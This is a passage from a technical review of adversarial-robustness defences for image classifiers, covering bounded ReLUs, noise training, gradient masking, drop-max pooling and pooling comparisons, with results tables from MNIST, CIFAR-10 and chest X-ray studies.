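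Capping a ReLU's output does not by itself guarantee any robustness. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the activations in a trained network can't exceed some maximum, whatever the image. A cap above that maximum changes nothing, and rescaling the weights and biases can then lower the cap to any positive value without changing the network's outputs. So for every ordinary ReLU network and any choice of cap, there is a bounded network that gives the same answer to every image, including every adversarial one.

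*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a similar problem with the hyperbolic tangent, which is bounded between −1 and 1. Adding this function just before the softmax made the logits small but did not improve robustness, because the function's inputs could still be large.

A cap can still make a difference because of how networks are trained. Training starts from small random weights and stops after a limited time, so a network with a low cap may never reach the rescaled weights that would undo the cap. Experiments are needed to determine whether the network ends up more robust.

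### Tests with FGSM

Zantedeschi and colleagues used MNIST digits to compare a plain network of three convolutional layers with a small ResNet, in which a shortcut carries the output of an early layer past several others. They trained a version of each design with each activation function, and attacked all four networks using FGSM with a perturbation budget of 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range. They also tested each network's adversarial inputs on the other three. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

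| Network under attack | Inputs built on plain, ReLU | Inputs built on plain, bounded | Inputs built on ResNet, ReLU | Inputs built on ResNet, bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, ReLU | 73.88 | 94.00 | 94.46 | 94.21 |
| Plain, bounded | 90.16 | 87.74 | 93.65 | 93.91 |
| ResNet, ReLU | 89.49 | 90.73 | 61.88 | 78.70 |
| ResNet, bounded | 88.26 | 90.02 | 75.94 | 58.51 |

In the white-box attacks (the table's diagonal), the cap raised the plain network's accuracy from 73.88% to 87.74% but lowered the ResNet's from 61.88% to 58.51%. Against inputs built on either ResNet, the plain network did slightly better without the cap.

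Zantedeschi and colleagues used the shortcut to test whether adversarial inputs work by switching off the right units. If so, a shortcut that brings back earlier values should help. It did not, so they attributed the attacks' success to errors building up from layer to layer and used only the plain design in their remaining experiments. The ResNet result is probably more relevant to medical imaging, since many diagnostic networks are ResNets, including the ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues attacked on breast ultrasound.

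FGSM is also the weakest of the three standard attacks. Zantedeschi and colleagues reported accuracy against only one other white-box attack, a variant that takes a small random step before the FGSM step. In a November 2017 talk, *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, they described CW as the strongest attack to date, but their CW results came from adversarial inputs built on a different network. They also showed a few digits altered by two other many-step attacks, to argue that the changes needed to fool their defence were large enough to see.

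### The cap or the noise?

The full defence combined the bounded ReLU with noise training, which is also called Gaussian data augmentation. For each training image, Zantedeschi and colleagues made ten copies with random noise added to every pixel, and trained the network to give all of them the same label:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\Delta x \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)}\big[J(\theta, x + \Delta x, y)\big]$$

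Here *J* is the loss and σ is the strength of the noise. Noise training minimises the average loss over random perturbations rather than the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises, so it doesn't require generating adversarial examples and takes much less computation.

Comparing noise training with and without the cap can show which half of the defence protects the network. Zantedeschi and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-10 photographs, using adversarial inputs they had built on an undefended ResNet. The DeepFool attack searches for the nearest input that changes the network's answer, and JSMA changes the most influential pixels one after another. The figures are again accuracies in per cent.

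| Network | FGSM | Random step + FGSM | DeepFool | JSMA | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 51.55 | 57.22 | 77.76 | 76.85 | 77.79 |
| Noise, ordinary ReLU | 59.96 | 71.93 | 76.80 | 76.45 | 76.61 |
| Noise, bounded ReLU | 55.65 | 69.43 | 74.97 | 74.73 | 74.78 |

The cap made the noise-trained network worse in all five columns, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The undefended network did best in the last three columns, which cover DeepFool, JSMA and CW. These attacks search for changes that only just fool the network they target, so the changes often do not fool another network. Those three columns therefore probably reflect accuracy on unaltered photographs more than resistance to attack.

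On MNIST the same comparison was closer. The cap gained 0.16 points against DeepFool and CW, but lost 4.75 points against FGSM with a random first step. In a white-box test on MNIST, Zantedeschi and colleagues gradually increased an FGSM perturbation until the network changed its answer. The average size needed, relative to the image, was 0.202 for the undefended network, 0.440 with noise training and 0.471 with noise training and the cap. This is the best result for the combination. But they also measured the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the image, and on that measure the cap cancelled the benefit of the noise. Sensitivity was 0.0609 for the undefended network, 0.0244 with noise training and 0.0753 with both.

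Later work supports the noise-training part of the defence. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on noisy CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD. Noise training improved robustness moderately. Adversarial training improved it more on CIFAR-10, the only dataset on which they could compare the two methods.

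They also explain why random noise should help against an attack that is anything but random. If the boundary between two classes is flat, the distance *d* from an image to the nearest error follows from the share μ of its noisy copies that the network gets wrong:

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of strength 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is about 0.23 from the original image. The noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph are about 5.54 from the original, more than twenty times as far. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% would move the nearest error to about 0.31. Real networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that most test images lay close to the line predicted for a flat boundary.

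Testing a network on noisy images is a quick way to check for masked gradients. A bounded ReLU that moves the decision boundary further from the inputs should usually improve accuracy on these images too. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that Athalye and colleagues had already broken. On noisy ImageNet photographs, none made fewer errors than an ordinary network.

On ImageNet, noise training lowered accuracy on foggy photographs from 60.0% to 54.0% and on low-contrast ones from 45.2% to 39.0%. A hospital that receives scans from several machines would want to check how contrast affects accuracy before using noise training.

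### The re-evaluation by Carlini and Wagner

Days after the talk, Carlini and Wagner (2017), who designed the CW attack, tested the defence in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*. They could not get the source code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description, with a cap of 1 and noise of strength 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10. They then ran their existing attack on it without changes.

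The attack picks a wrong class *k* and searches for the image *x′* that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq k} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_k,\ 0\Big),$$

where *Z* stands for the logits. The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. The second is positive as long as some other class has a higher logit than *k*, and zero once the attack has succeeded. A search over the constant *c* finds the balance between them that gives the smallest successful change. The attack has no perturbation budget, so its result is a distance and not a robust accuracy. A more robust network should force the attacker to go further.

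Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of each set, choosing a wrong class at random for each image. The attack succeeded on every image in every network. The table shows the average Euclidean distance it needed.

| Network | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | 0.56 |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| Noise training | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Noise training and bounded ReLU | 2.58 | 0.67 |

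The cap alone increased the distance by about 5% on the digits and 4% on the photographs. Noise training alone increased it by 30% and 18%. Adding the cap to noise training reduced the distance slightly on MNIST and raised it by 0.01 on CIFAR-10, differences small enough to come from chance in training. (Carlini and Wagner give the gain of the full defence on MNIST as 30%, but their own figures work out at 26%, and the 30% fits noise training alone.)

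A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, so a distance of 0.56 amounts to a typical change of about 2.6 grey levels in each. The full defence raises that to about 3.1. Carlini and Wagner found the altered images no easier to spot than those for an undefended network, which contradicts the main claim made for the defence. They add that adversarial training increases the distance much more.

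An attack without a budget should always succeed eventually, so the 100% success rate mainly confirms that the attack worked properly on the capped networks. The evidence against the cap is that the attack needed only slightly larger changes to fool these networks than to fool uncapped ones. This result comes from rebuilt networks and uses Euclidean distance instead of the largest change to any one pixel, so it does not directly measure accuracy at a budget of 0.1. But it suggests that the 14-point gain under FGSM reflects a weakness of FGSM, which takes a single step based on one gradient calculation. Units at their cap contribute nothing to that gradient.

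Zantedeschi and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Other researchers still cite the defence. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as improving robustness against FGSM, which is accurate for the plain network on MNIST.

### Much lower caps

A cap of 1 is fairly high for a network whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. In a workshop paper, *Is ReLU Adversarially Robust?*, Sooksatra, Hamerly and Rivas (2023) tried caps as low as 0.01. They took the idea of capping from ReLU6, a capped function in a network design for mobile phones, and did not cite the 2017 defence.

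They first measured how perturbations grow. They trained MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 392, 196 and 98 units, attacked them with PGD, and recorded how far the values in each layer moved. The movement became large in the later layers when the caps were high, but stayed small when they were low. The caps alone guarantee part of this result, because if every value in a layer lies between 0 and 0.01, no value can move by more than 0.01, whether or not the network is robust. The next layer can amplify the movement again, as in the rescaling example.

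Sooksatra and colleagues seem to have noticed this problem in the sigmoid. They consider making it steeper, so that it levels off sooner, but reject the idea because training could shrink the weights in front of it and undo the change. The identity *f_t*(*z*) = *t* · *f*₁(*z*/*t*) shows that training can undo a ReLU's cap in the same way, although they believe the capped ReLU does not have this weakness.

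Their main experiment used a network with two hidden layers and a cap on the second. The FGSM and PGD attacks had a budget of 0.1, and the CW attack had no fixed budget. The figures below are percentage accuracy on MNIST digits without adversarial training.

| Attack | No cap | Cap of 1 | Cap of 0.1 | Cap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered digits) | 98.49 | 98.46 | 98.06 | 97.88 |
| FGSM | 41.77 | 41.24 | 68.04 | 92.37 |
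| PGD | 9.47 | 7.45 | 39.79 | 89.61 |
| CW (no budget) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.56 | 8.07 |

A cap of 1, the value Zantedeschi and colleagues had used, lowered accuracy under PGD by two points here. A cap of 0.01 raised it from 9.47% to 89.61%, while accuracy on unaltered digits fell by less than one point. If the 89.61% reflected true robustness, it would be a remarkable gain from changing one line of code.

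The CW row cannot settle the question, because the attack had no limit on how much it could change a digit. Sooksatra and colleagues say this is why CW is so effective. Its successes may include changes far larger than 0.1 per pixel, but they do not report the distances. A fair comparison would need those distances, as in Carlini and Wagner's test, or a version of CW with a limit. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a public software library, describes a version that keeps every pixel change below a chosen limit.

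The rise from 0% to 8.07% is more likely a sign of a problem with the attack than of lower caps making networks more robust, as Sooksatra and colleagues conclude, because no network can withstand an attack that has no limit on how much it can change the image. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that classify marks on scanned ballots, uses the same reasoning to attribute one of its own results to gradient masking. A many-step attack left a network with 16% accuracy even though it could change every pixel from black to white. With a cap of 0.01, accuracy under CW was also almost the same whether the MNIST network had no adversarial training (8.07%), FGSM training (8.21%) or PGD training (8.00%), which is consistent with the attack never getting started on a fixed share of digits.

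### Reading zero gradients as robustness

To find zero gradients, Sooksatra and colleagues changed PGD to continue after it had fooled the network, until the gradient was zero. They then measured the Euclidean distance from the original digit to the point where PGD stopped. They took a short distance as evidence of robustness, because an attacker who meets a zero gradient can no longer use FGSM or PGD.

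This is true of those attacks but not of the network. Suppose a network calls a scan malignant when the score

$$300 \cdot f_{0.01}(z) - 1.5$$

is positive, where *z* is a value computed from the image. For one scan *z* is 0.02. That is above the cap, so the function returns 0.01 and the score is 1.5. A small change in *z* does not alter the score and the gradient is zero. By the zero-gradient measure the distance is 0, the best possible result. But if the attacker lowers *z* by 0.016, to 0.004, the score falls to −0.3 and the diagnosis changes to benign. The adversarial input was close by all along, and PGD could not see the way to it.

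An attacker who knows about the cap can easily get around it. With BPDA, the attacker calculates the gradient using the slope of an ordinary ReLU above the cap, and the gradient then points towards lowering *z*. The attacker could also use a black-box attack, but Sooksatra and colleagues tried neither method.

Networks that did well under PGD also had zero gradients close to the original digits, which Sooksatra and colleagues took as confirmation of their earlier results. Gradient masking would produce the same pattern, because PGD fails wherever the gradient is zero. Masking could also explain their finding that a cap works best on the smaller of two layers. The gradient is zero only when every unit in the layer is either off or at its cap, which is more likely when there are fewer units.

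A second check has the same flaw. Sooksatra and colleagues used the gradients of the logits to calculate how sensitive each pixel of a handwritten five was to attack, then added up the results. The total was 26.194 with an ordinary ReLU, 7.439 with a cap of 1, and 0.0 with caps of 0.1 and 0.01. A total of exactly zero most likely means that the gradient had vanished. Even CW would fail on such a digit, although it works with the logits directly.

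The networks that also had adversarial training give the clearest evidence of masking. The table shows their percentage accuracy on MNIST digits.

| Adversarial training | Cap | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | None | 98.26 | 91.44 | 85.12 |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 97.10 | 94.07 | 96.36 |
| PGD | None | 98.67 | 91.85 | 86.74 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 98.09 | 92.64 | 92.85 |
| PGD | 0.01 | 96.55 | 89.21 | 95.43 |

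Without a cap on the ReLU, PGD did more damage than FGSM, as expected. With a cap of 0.01 and FGSM training, the stronger attack did less damage: accuracy was 96.36% under PGD and 94.07% under FGSM. This is more surprising because a network trained on FGSM inputs should resist FGSM better than PGD. After PGD training, the gap was over six points. PGD took ten steps of 0.01, just enough to use up the budget of 0.1, so it could have matched FGSM by moving in the same direction ten times, but it changed the accuracy of the FGSM-trained network by less than one point.

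A flat region would explain this. FGSM makes one jump of 0.1, which may carry the image across the region and over the boundary. Each PGD step is a tenth as long, so the image would land in the flat region, where the gradient is zero and the attack can't move it further. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which tests a different change to activations on CIFAR-10, shows the normal pattern, with accuracy always lower under 100 steps of PGD than under 20 steps or under FGSM.

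This does not prove that the network with a cap of 0.01 is as weak as an ordinary one. Some of the 89.61% may reflect real robustness, particularly on digits, which are almost entirely black and white. But Sooksatra and colleagues used no attack that could show whether the network resisted because its decision boundary was far from the inputs or because there was no gradient to follow.

The same mistake still appears in other fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) is about networks that detect intrusions in computer traffic. It attributes the ordinary ReLU's "superior robustness" to gradient masking, on the grounds that a zero gradient for negative values makes it harder for an attack to find adversarial inputs.

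### Larger networks and medical images

Sooksatra and colleagues state that their method is limited to small datasets such as MNIST. A unit at its cap has no gradient during training, so the network cannot learn from it, and with very low caps even their MNIST networks could not fit the digits. They expect this problem to be worse in large networks and say that CIFAR-10 and ImageNet would need additional techniques. They also expect convolutional layers to be affected less than fully connected ones, which might help diagnostic networks, but they tested only fully connected layers.

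Combining a bounded activation with adversarial training on larger images has so far brought no obvious benefit. Dang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with eleven activation functions, including HardTanh, which is bounded above and below, and compared them mainly under FGSM. The ordinary ReLU was usually best. Some of the others beat it either on unaltered photographs or under attack, but none beat it on both.

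Nobody appears to have published a test of bounded ReLU as a defence on medical images. The nearest evidence comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and neither is a good substitute for ultrasound scans. An MNIST digit has no speckle and only 784 pixels, far fewer than the breast scans that Sun and colleagues used. Sooksatra and colleagues also allowed changes of 0.1 per pixel, about five times the 5/255 used on the ultrasound images, so their percentages would not apply to ultrasound even if the attacks had been sound.

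## How does a drop-max layer work, and how does it compare with other pooling?

A bounded ReLU caps every large value in a layer, while a drop-max layer removes only the largest value from each pooling window. If a window holds 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, max-pooling returns the largest value, 0.9, and average pooling returns the mean, 0.55. A drop-max layer discards the 0.9 and returns the second-largest value, 0.6.

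The table shows how the three outputs respond when an attacker changes the window.

| Change | Values | Max | Average | Drop-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Raise 0.2 to 3.0 | 3.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 0.9 |
| Add 0.1 to every value | 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.7 |

The large value, 3.0, becomes the max-pooling output and raises the average by 0.7. It raises the drop-max output by only 0.3, because the layer discards the 3.0 and returns the next-highest value, 0.9. Raising the 3.0 to 3,000 would not change the drop-max output any further. But when every value rises by 0.1, all three outputs rise by 0.1.

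Sun and colleagues used only one drop-max layer, which replaced the first max-pooling layer near the start of a ResNet-50. Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022), in *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*, note that many modern ResNets have just one max-pooling layer and that some other well-known designs have none. Designs without max pooling have no layer for drop-max to replace.

### Where the gradient goes

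Sun and colleagues object to max-pooling because white-box attacks follow the gradient, and the gradient passes through the maximum. In the example window, the slope of the max-pooling output is 1 with respect to the 0.9 and 0 with respect to the other three values. With average pooling, the slope is 0.25 with respect to each of the four values. With drop-max, it is 1 with respect to the 0.6 and 0 with respect to the others.

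A drop-max layer therefore passes on the gradient at full strength, but through a different value than max-pooling does. An attacker who raises the 0.6 to 0.7 changes the output by 0.1, just as raising the 0.9 to 1.0 would with max-pooling. The attacker doesn't need to know about the layer, because the software that calculates the gradient finds the right value automatically.

The two layers differ more when the values are close together. If all four are 0.6, an attacker can raise the max-pooling output by changing one value, but has to change two to raise the drop-max output. Lowering the output requires changing all four values with max-pooling, but only three with drop-max.

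Close values can also weaken a gradient-based attack without making the network any more robust, because the selected value can change position during the attack. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, compared handwritten digits before and after 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3. The maximum had moved to a different position in 40.9% of cases in the first pooling layer of their network and in 18.1% in the second. The second-largest value would probably move more often, because it can lose its rank either by overtaking the largest or by falling behind the third-largest.

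In *Exploiting Vulnerability of Pooling in Convolutional Neural Networks by Strict Layer-Output Manipulation*, Zhao and Li (2020) designed an attack that exploits how pooling keeps some values and deletes others. They concluded that pooling tends to be more vulnerable than a network's other operations. Drop-max also keeps one value per window, so a similar attack on it seems possible.

### A theorem about one false value

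In 2026, Xian, Kosheleva and colleagues, in *Why drop-max is effective in making convolutional neural networks (CNNs) more robust*, gave a mathematical reason for choosing the second-largest value. Min Xian also co-wrote the ultrasound paper that proposed the layer, so this is not an independent assessment.

If a linear layer has *n* equal weights that add up to 1, it shrinks a change to one input to 1/*n* of its size, whereas max-pooling can pass the same change on in full. When one of the inputs might be false, no function can always recover the original maximum, because the false value may have replaced it. The goal is therefore to replace max-pooling with a function whose output stays close to the original maximum.

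Let *y*₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ *y*₍ₙ₎ be the original values in increasing order, and let *x* be the same values after someone has replaced one of them. Xian and colleagues call a function *f* robust if, for every set of original values and every replacement,

$$y_{(n-2)} \le f(x_1, \dots, x_n) \le y_{(n)}.$$

The output must lie between the third-largest and the largest of the original values. A proof shows that only the function returning the second-largest value, *x*₍ₙ₋₁₎, always meets this condition.

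Suppose an attacker replaces one of the four values in the example window, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Only the replacement can be larger than 0.9, so the second-largest value is at most 0.9. At least two of the three largest originals (0.5, 0.6 and 0.9) remain, so the second-largest value is at least 0.5. The layer outputs this second-largest value, so its output stays between 0.5 and 0.9 whichever value the attacker replaces and whatever the replacement is.

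No other function qualifies. Suppose the values after the attack are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and we can't tell which one is false. If the 0.9 replaced a 0.1, the originals were 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and the output must not exceed 0.6, the largest of them. If the 0.2 replaced a 1.0, the originals were 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, and the output must be at least 0.6, the third-largest. Only 0.6 satisfies both conditions. The general proof uses the same two cases, in which the attack replaced either the smallest or the largest original value.

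Xian and colleagues also show that a stricter condition, requiring the output to lie between the second-largest and largest original values, is impossible to meet. If the original values are 1, 2 and 3, and a 0 replaces the 3, the second-largest value falls from 2 to 1, below the required range of 2 to 3.

The result depends on the definition of robustness. If the definition also allowed outputs down to the fourth-largest original value, a layer that returned the third-largest value would qualify too. The definition also assumes that a good output is close to the original maximum. This rules out average pooling from the start, even though a network trained with average pooling doesn't need to approximate the maximum.

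### Several false values

Xian and colleagues then consider an attacker who replaces *k* values. They state that the only robust function is *x*₍ₙ₋ₖ₎, which discards the *k* largest values and returns the next one, and that its output lies between *y*₍ₙ₋₍ₖ₊₁₎₎ and *y*₍ₙ₎.

The stated lower limit is wrong when *k* is 2 or more, as one of the paper's examples shows. Suppose the original values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and zeros replace the 4 and the 5. In order, the values are now 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Discarding the two largest leaves 1 as the output, which is below the stated limit of *y*₍₂₎ = 2.

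Lowering the limit to *y*₍ₙ₋₂ₖ₎ corrects the theorem, provided that the window has at least 2*k* + 1 values. Of the 2*k* + 1 largest original values, at least *k* + 1 remain after the attack, so the output cannot fall below the smallest of those 2*k* + 1. The argument that no other function qualifies also works with this limit. For a single false value, the corrected and original limits are the same.

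Under the corrected theorem, the guarantee weakens quickly as the attacker replaces more values. ResNet-50 pools over windows of nine values. If an attacker can replace four of them, the robust choice is the fifth-largest value, which is the median, and the theorem guarantees only that the output stays between the smallest and largest of the original nine. If the attacker can replace five, there is no guarantee, because five extremely high or low values could push the median outside that range.

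### Attacks that change every pixel

The theorem does not cover L∞ attacks, which can change every pixel a little.

Suppose an attack changes no value in a window by more than η. In the example, the two largest values were both at least 0.6, so after the attack both are at least 0.6 − η, and the second-largest value cannot have fallen by more than η. By similar reasoning, it cannot rise by more than η, and it rises by exactly η if the attacker adds η to every value. The second-largest value therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the L∞ norm, as do the maximum and the average.

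The theorem doesn't necessarily apply to a change in a single pixel either, because a convolution comes before the pooling. The first layer of ResNet-50 has filters of 7 × 7 pixels that move two pixels at a time. A given pixel can lie under a filter at up to four positions across and four down, so it can affect up to 16 outputs in each channel. These outputs form a 4 × 4 block, which is large enough to contain a whole 3 × 3 pooling window, so one altered pixel can change all nine values in a window.

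A convolution could still turn a perturbation into one large spike, which a drop-max layer would remove. But the perturbation budget limits the spike's size. With a budget of 5/255, a 7 × 7 filter with weights of size 0.1 can change a value by at most about 0.1. Raising a value from 0.2 to 3.0, as in the first table, would require weights almost thirty times as large.

Because filter positions overlap, drop-max is also less likely to erase a small calcification. A bright spot one pixel wide affects several neighbouring outputs, so the second-largest value may still carry much of the response. But when the two largest values are nearly equal, drop-max gives almost the same output as max-pooling, for adversarial inputs as well as calcifications.

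### Average pooling and noise

Nobody appears to have compared drop-max directly with average pooling. There is much more evidence on how average pooling compares with max-pooling, and it helps to show which properties of a pooling layer matter.

Average pooling has an advantage when we measure perturbations by Euclidean distance. A perturbation of length 1 can move the average of four values by at most 0.5, but it can move the maximum or the second-largest value by the full 1. With *k* values in the window, the limit for the average is 1/√*k*. The advantage disappears in the L∞ norm, because an attacker can push all the values in the same direction.

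*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compares average pooling and max-pooling when each value receives independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². Averaging *k* values reduces the variance to σ²/*k*, or σ²/4 for a 2 × 2 window, because random noise rarely pushes all the values in the same direction. Max-pooling adds an upward bias because it tends to pick a value that the noise has raised.

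Drop-max reduces the upward bias that noise causes in max pooling, but does not remove it. In a 3 × 3 window where all nine true values are equal and the noise is independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the maximum is too high by 1.49σ on average, and the second-largest value, which drop-max outputs, by 0.93σ. The smaller bias might be useful on noisy scans, although ultrasound speckle doesn't behave like independent Gaussian noise.

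Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, studied the pooling step just before the final classifier, which reduces a whole feature map to one number. They assume that random noise changes the values of an *H* × *W* map independently, by amounts between *a* and *b* that average zero. The probability that the pooled number moves by γ or more is then at most

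$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2HW\gamma^2}{(b-a)^2}\right) \text{ for average pooling, and } \frac{(b-a)\sqrt{\log\sqrt{2HW}}}{\gamma} \text{ for max-pooling.}$$

As the map grows, the first bound falls quickly and the second rises slowly. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger maps make a network more stable with average pooling and less stable with max-pooling.

The bound for max-pooling doesn't support that conclusion, which has to rest on the experiments instead. No value can change by more than *b* − *a*, so only values of γ up to *b* − *a* matter. For all of these, the bound is greater than 1 if the map has four or more values, so it doesn't limit the probability, which can never be greater than 1.

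### Tests with PGD

In adversarially trained networks, Zheng and colleagues compared the two kinds of pooling between layers, and Xu and colleagues compared them at the final pooling step. The budget was 0.3 on MNIST digits and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

| Source | Network and images | PGD steps | Max | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Small network, MNIST | 40 | 89.33 | 91.56 |
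| Zheng and colleagues | Small network, MNIST | 100 | 81.98 | 87.48 |
| Zheng and colleagues | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 45.69 | 47.09 |
| Zheng and colleagues | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 51.65 | 52.59 |
| Xu and colleagues | ResNet18 with 4 × 4 maps, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 53.29 | 53.50 |
| Xu and colleagues | ResNet18 with 8 × 8 maps, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 52.87 | 55.37 |
| Xu and colleagues | ResNet18 with 16 × 16 maps, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 50.17 | 54.96 |
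| Xu and colleagues | ViT-tiny (a small vision transformer), CIFAR-10 | 20 | 33.03 | 34.15 |

Average pooling did better in every row, by 0.2 to 5.5 points, though part of this advantage probably has little to do with attacks. With 16 × 16 maps, the network with max-pooling was also about four points less accurate on unaltered photographs (78.59% against 82.65%), which could account for most of its 4.8-point deficit under PGD.

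The attack may also have been too weak for differences this small to be reliable. When Xu and colleagues tested the standard ResNet18 (4 × 4 maps, average pooling) with AutoAttack, its accuracy fell from 53.50% to 49.71%, a larger drop than most of the gaps in the table. On MNIST, going from 40 to 100 steps of PGD lowered the max-pooling network's accuracy by more than seven points, so the 40-step figure was clearly too high.

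Zheng and colleagues attribute max-pooling's weakness to lost information, since a 2 × 2 window keeps one value and discards three. They got this idea from looking for the weak layers in an MNIST network. They trained image generators to reconstruct a digit image from each layer's values, gave that image to the network, and measured how much accuracy fell from one layer to the next. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell by about 26 and 12 points at the two layers that included max-pooling, and by 47 points at the first convolution, which had no pooling.

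Drop-max discards as many values as max pooling, so it shouldn't help if the problem is lost information. It could help only if the largest value in a window is less reliable than the second-largest, which these experiments did not test.

### Results that favour max-pooling

Matoba and colleagues found that max-pooling made networks more robust. They took a CIFAR-10 network with four max-pooling layers and made three versions that replaced these layers with strided convolutions, which shrink a feature map by moving the filter more than one position at a time. Under FGSM, the original network was more robust than two of the three versions. The third was as robust as the original but needed more than twice as many parameters.

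They had expected this because the output of max-pooling depends only on the largest value, while a convolution responds to all its inputs. Their result doesn't contradict the tests with PGD, because they did not compare max-pooling with average pooling. A strided convolution has learned weights that can be large and differ in sign, whereas the weights of average pooling are fixed, equal and small.

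In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) prove that each average-pooling layer with *a* inputs shrinks the gradient by a factor of √*a*. This is because average pooling uses weights of 1/*a*, while the random weights of a convolution with *a* inputs have a typical size of about 1/√*a* at the start of training. A 2 × 2 window therefore halves the gradient, and three such layers would reduce it to an eighth.

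They then trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks with each of three methods: average pooling, max-pooling and strided convolution. Accuracy on unaltered photographs was almost the same for all three, and the networks with average pooling were the most robust. But the benefit was smaller than predicted, because training made their gradients about ten times as large.

Matoba and colleagues also used only FGSM, which may not be strong enough to show the difference. On Zheng and colleagues' MNIST networks, max-pooling and average pooling were 0.1 points apart under FGSM and 5.5 points apart under 100 steps of PGD. Lee and Chandrakasan found that FGSM weakens most when the maximum changes position, so some of max-pooling's apparent advantage over strided convolution may come from a weaker attack.

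Max-pooling has a more solid advantage in malware detection. *More Is Never Less* (2026) considers attackers who hide a malicious app by adding harmless features to it. If a network adds up evidence from all features, enough harmless ones can outweigh the malicious ones. With max-pooling, added features can never lower the strongest signal. They can't lower the second-strongest either, so drop-max would share this property. The protection does not extend to medical images, because someone attacking a scan can darken pixels as well as brighten them.

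### Pooling in transformers

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers called a token, and often pools all the tokens into one list before the final layer. *Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) derives upper bounds on how often two similar inputs produce clearly different pooled outputs. With *n* tokens of *d* numbers each, the bound is proportional to 1/√*n* for average pooling, √*n* for summing, and √min(*n*, *d*) for max-pooling. If a network keeps just one token, the factor is 1.

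For a network with 196 patches and 384 numbers per token, the factor is 1/14 for average pooling and 14 for max-pooling. Much of this gap arises because the bounds measure distance with the operator norm, which can be much smaller than the Euclidean distance when many tokens change in different ways. With Euclidean distance over all the tokens, the factor is still 1/14 for average pooling but falls to 1 for max-pooling, and it would also be 1 for drop-max.

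Ennadir and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to images, text and time series. Summing the tokens gave the least stable outputs, while average pooling stayed stable. On unaltered images, a small vision transformer was less accurate with max-pooling than with average pooling, scoring 84.96% against 90.14% on CIFAR-10 and 56.81% against 71.48% on photographs of 200 bird species. Gaussian noise is much easier to resist than PGD, though. Under PGD, max-pooling and average pooling were only 1.1 points apart in Xu and colleagues' standard vision transformer.

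### Changing the pooling on chest X-rays

The measured comparisons so far used digits, photographs, text or time series. Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared average pooling with max-pooling on medical images. They trained two large networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, to separate X-rays showing any of 14 chest conditions from those with no finding. They also made a version of each with average pooling instead of max-pooling, and attacked all four networks with ten methods, using 200 test images.

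The table gives accuracy in per cent. The transferred PGD attack used adversarial inputs built using the other network design, and the remaining attacks targeted each network directly.

| Attack | Inception-ResNet, max | Inception-ResNet, average | NASNet, max | NASNet, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| FGSM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Transferred PGD | 43 | 52 | 51 | 58 |
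| Contrast reduction | 10 | 24 | 41 | 41 |
| Gaussian noise | 32 | 14 | 30 | 48 |
| Local search for sensitive pixels | 65 | 62 | 32 | 72 |
| Single pixel | 70 | 71 | 73 | 72 |

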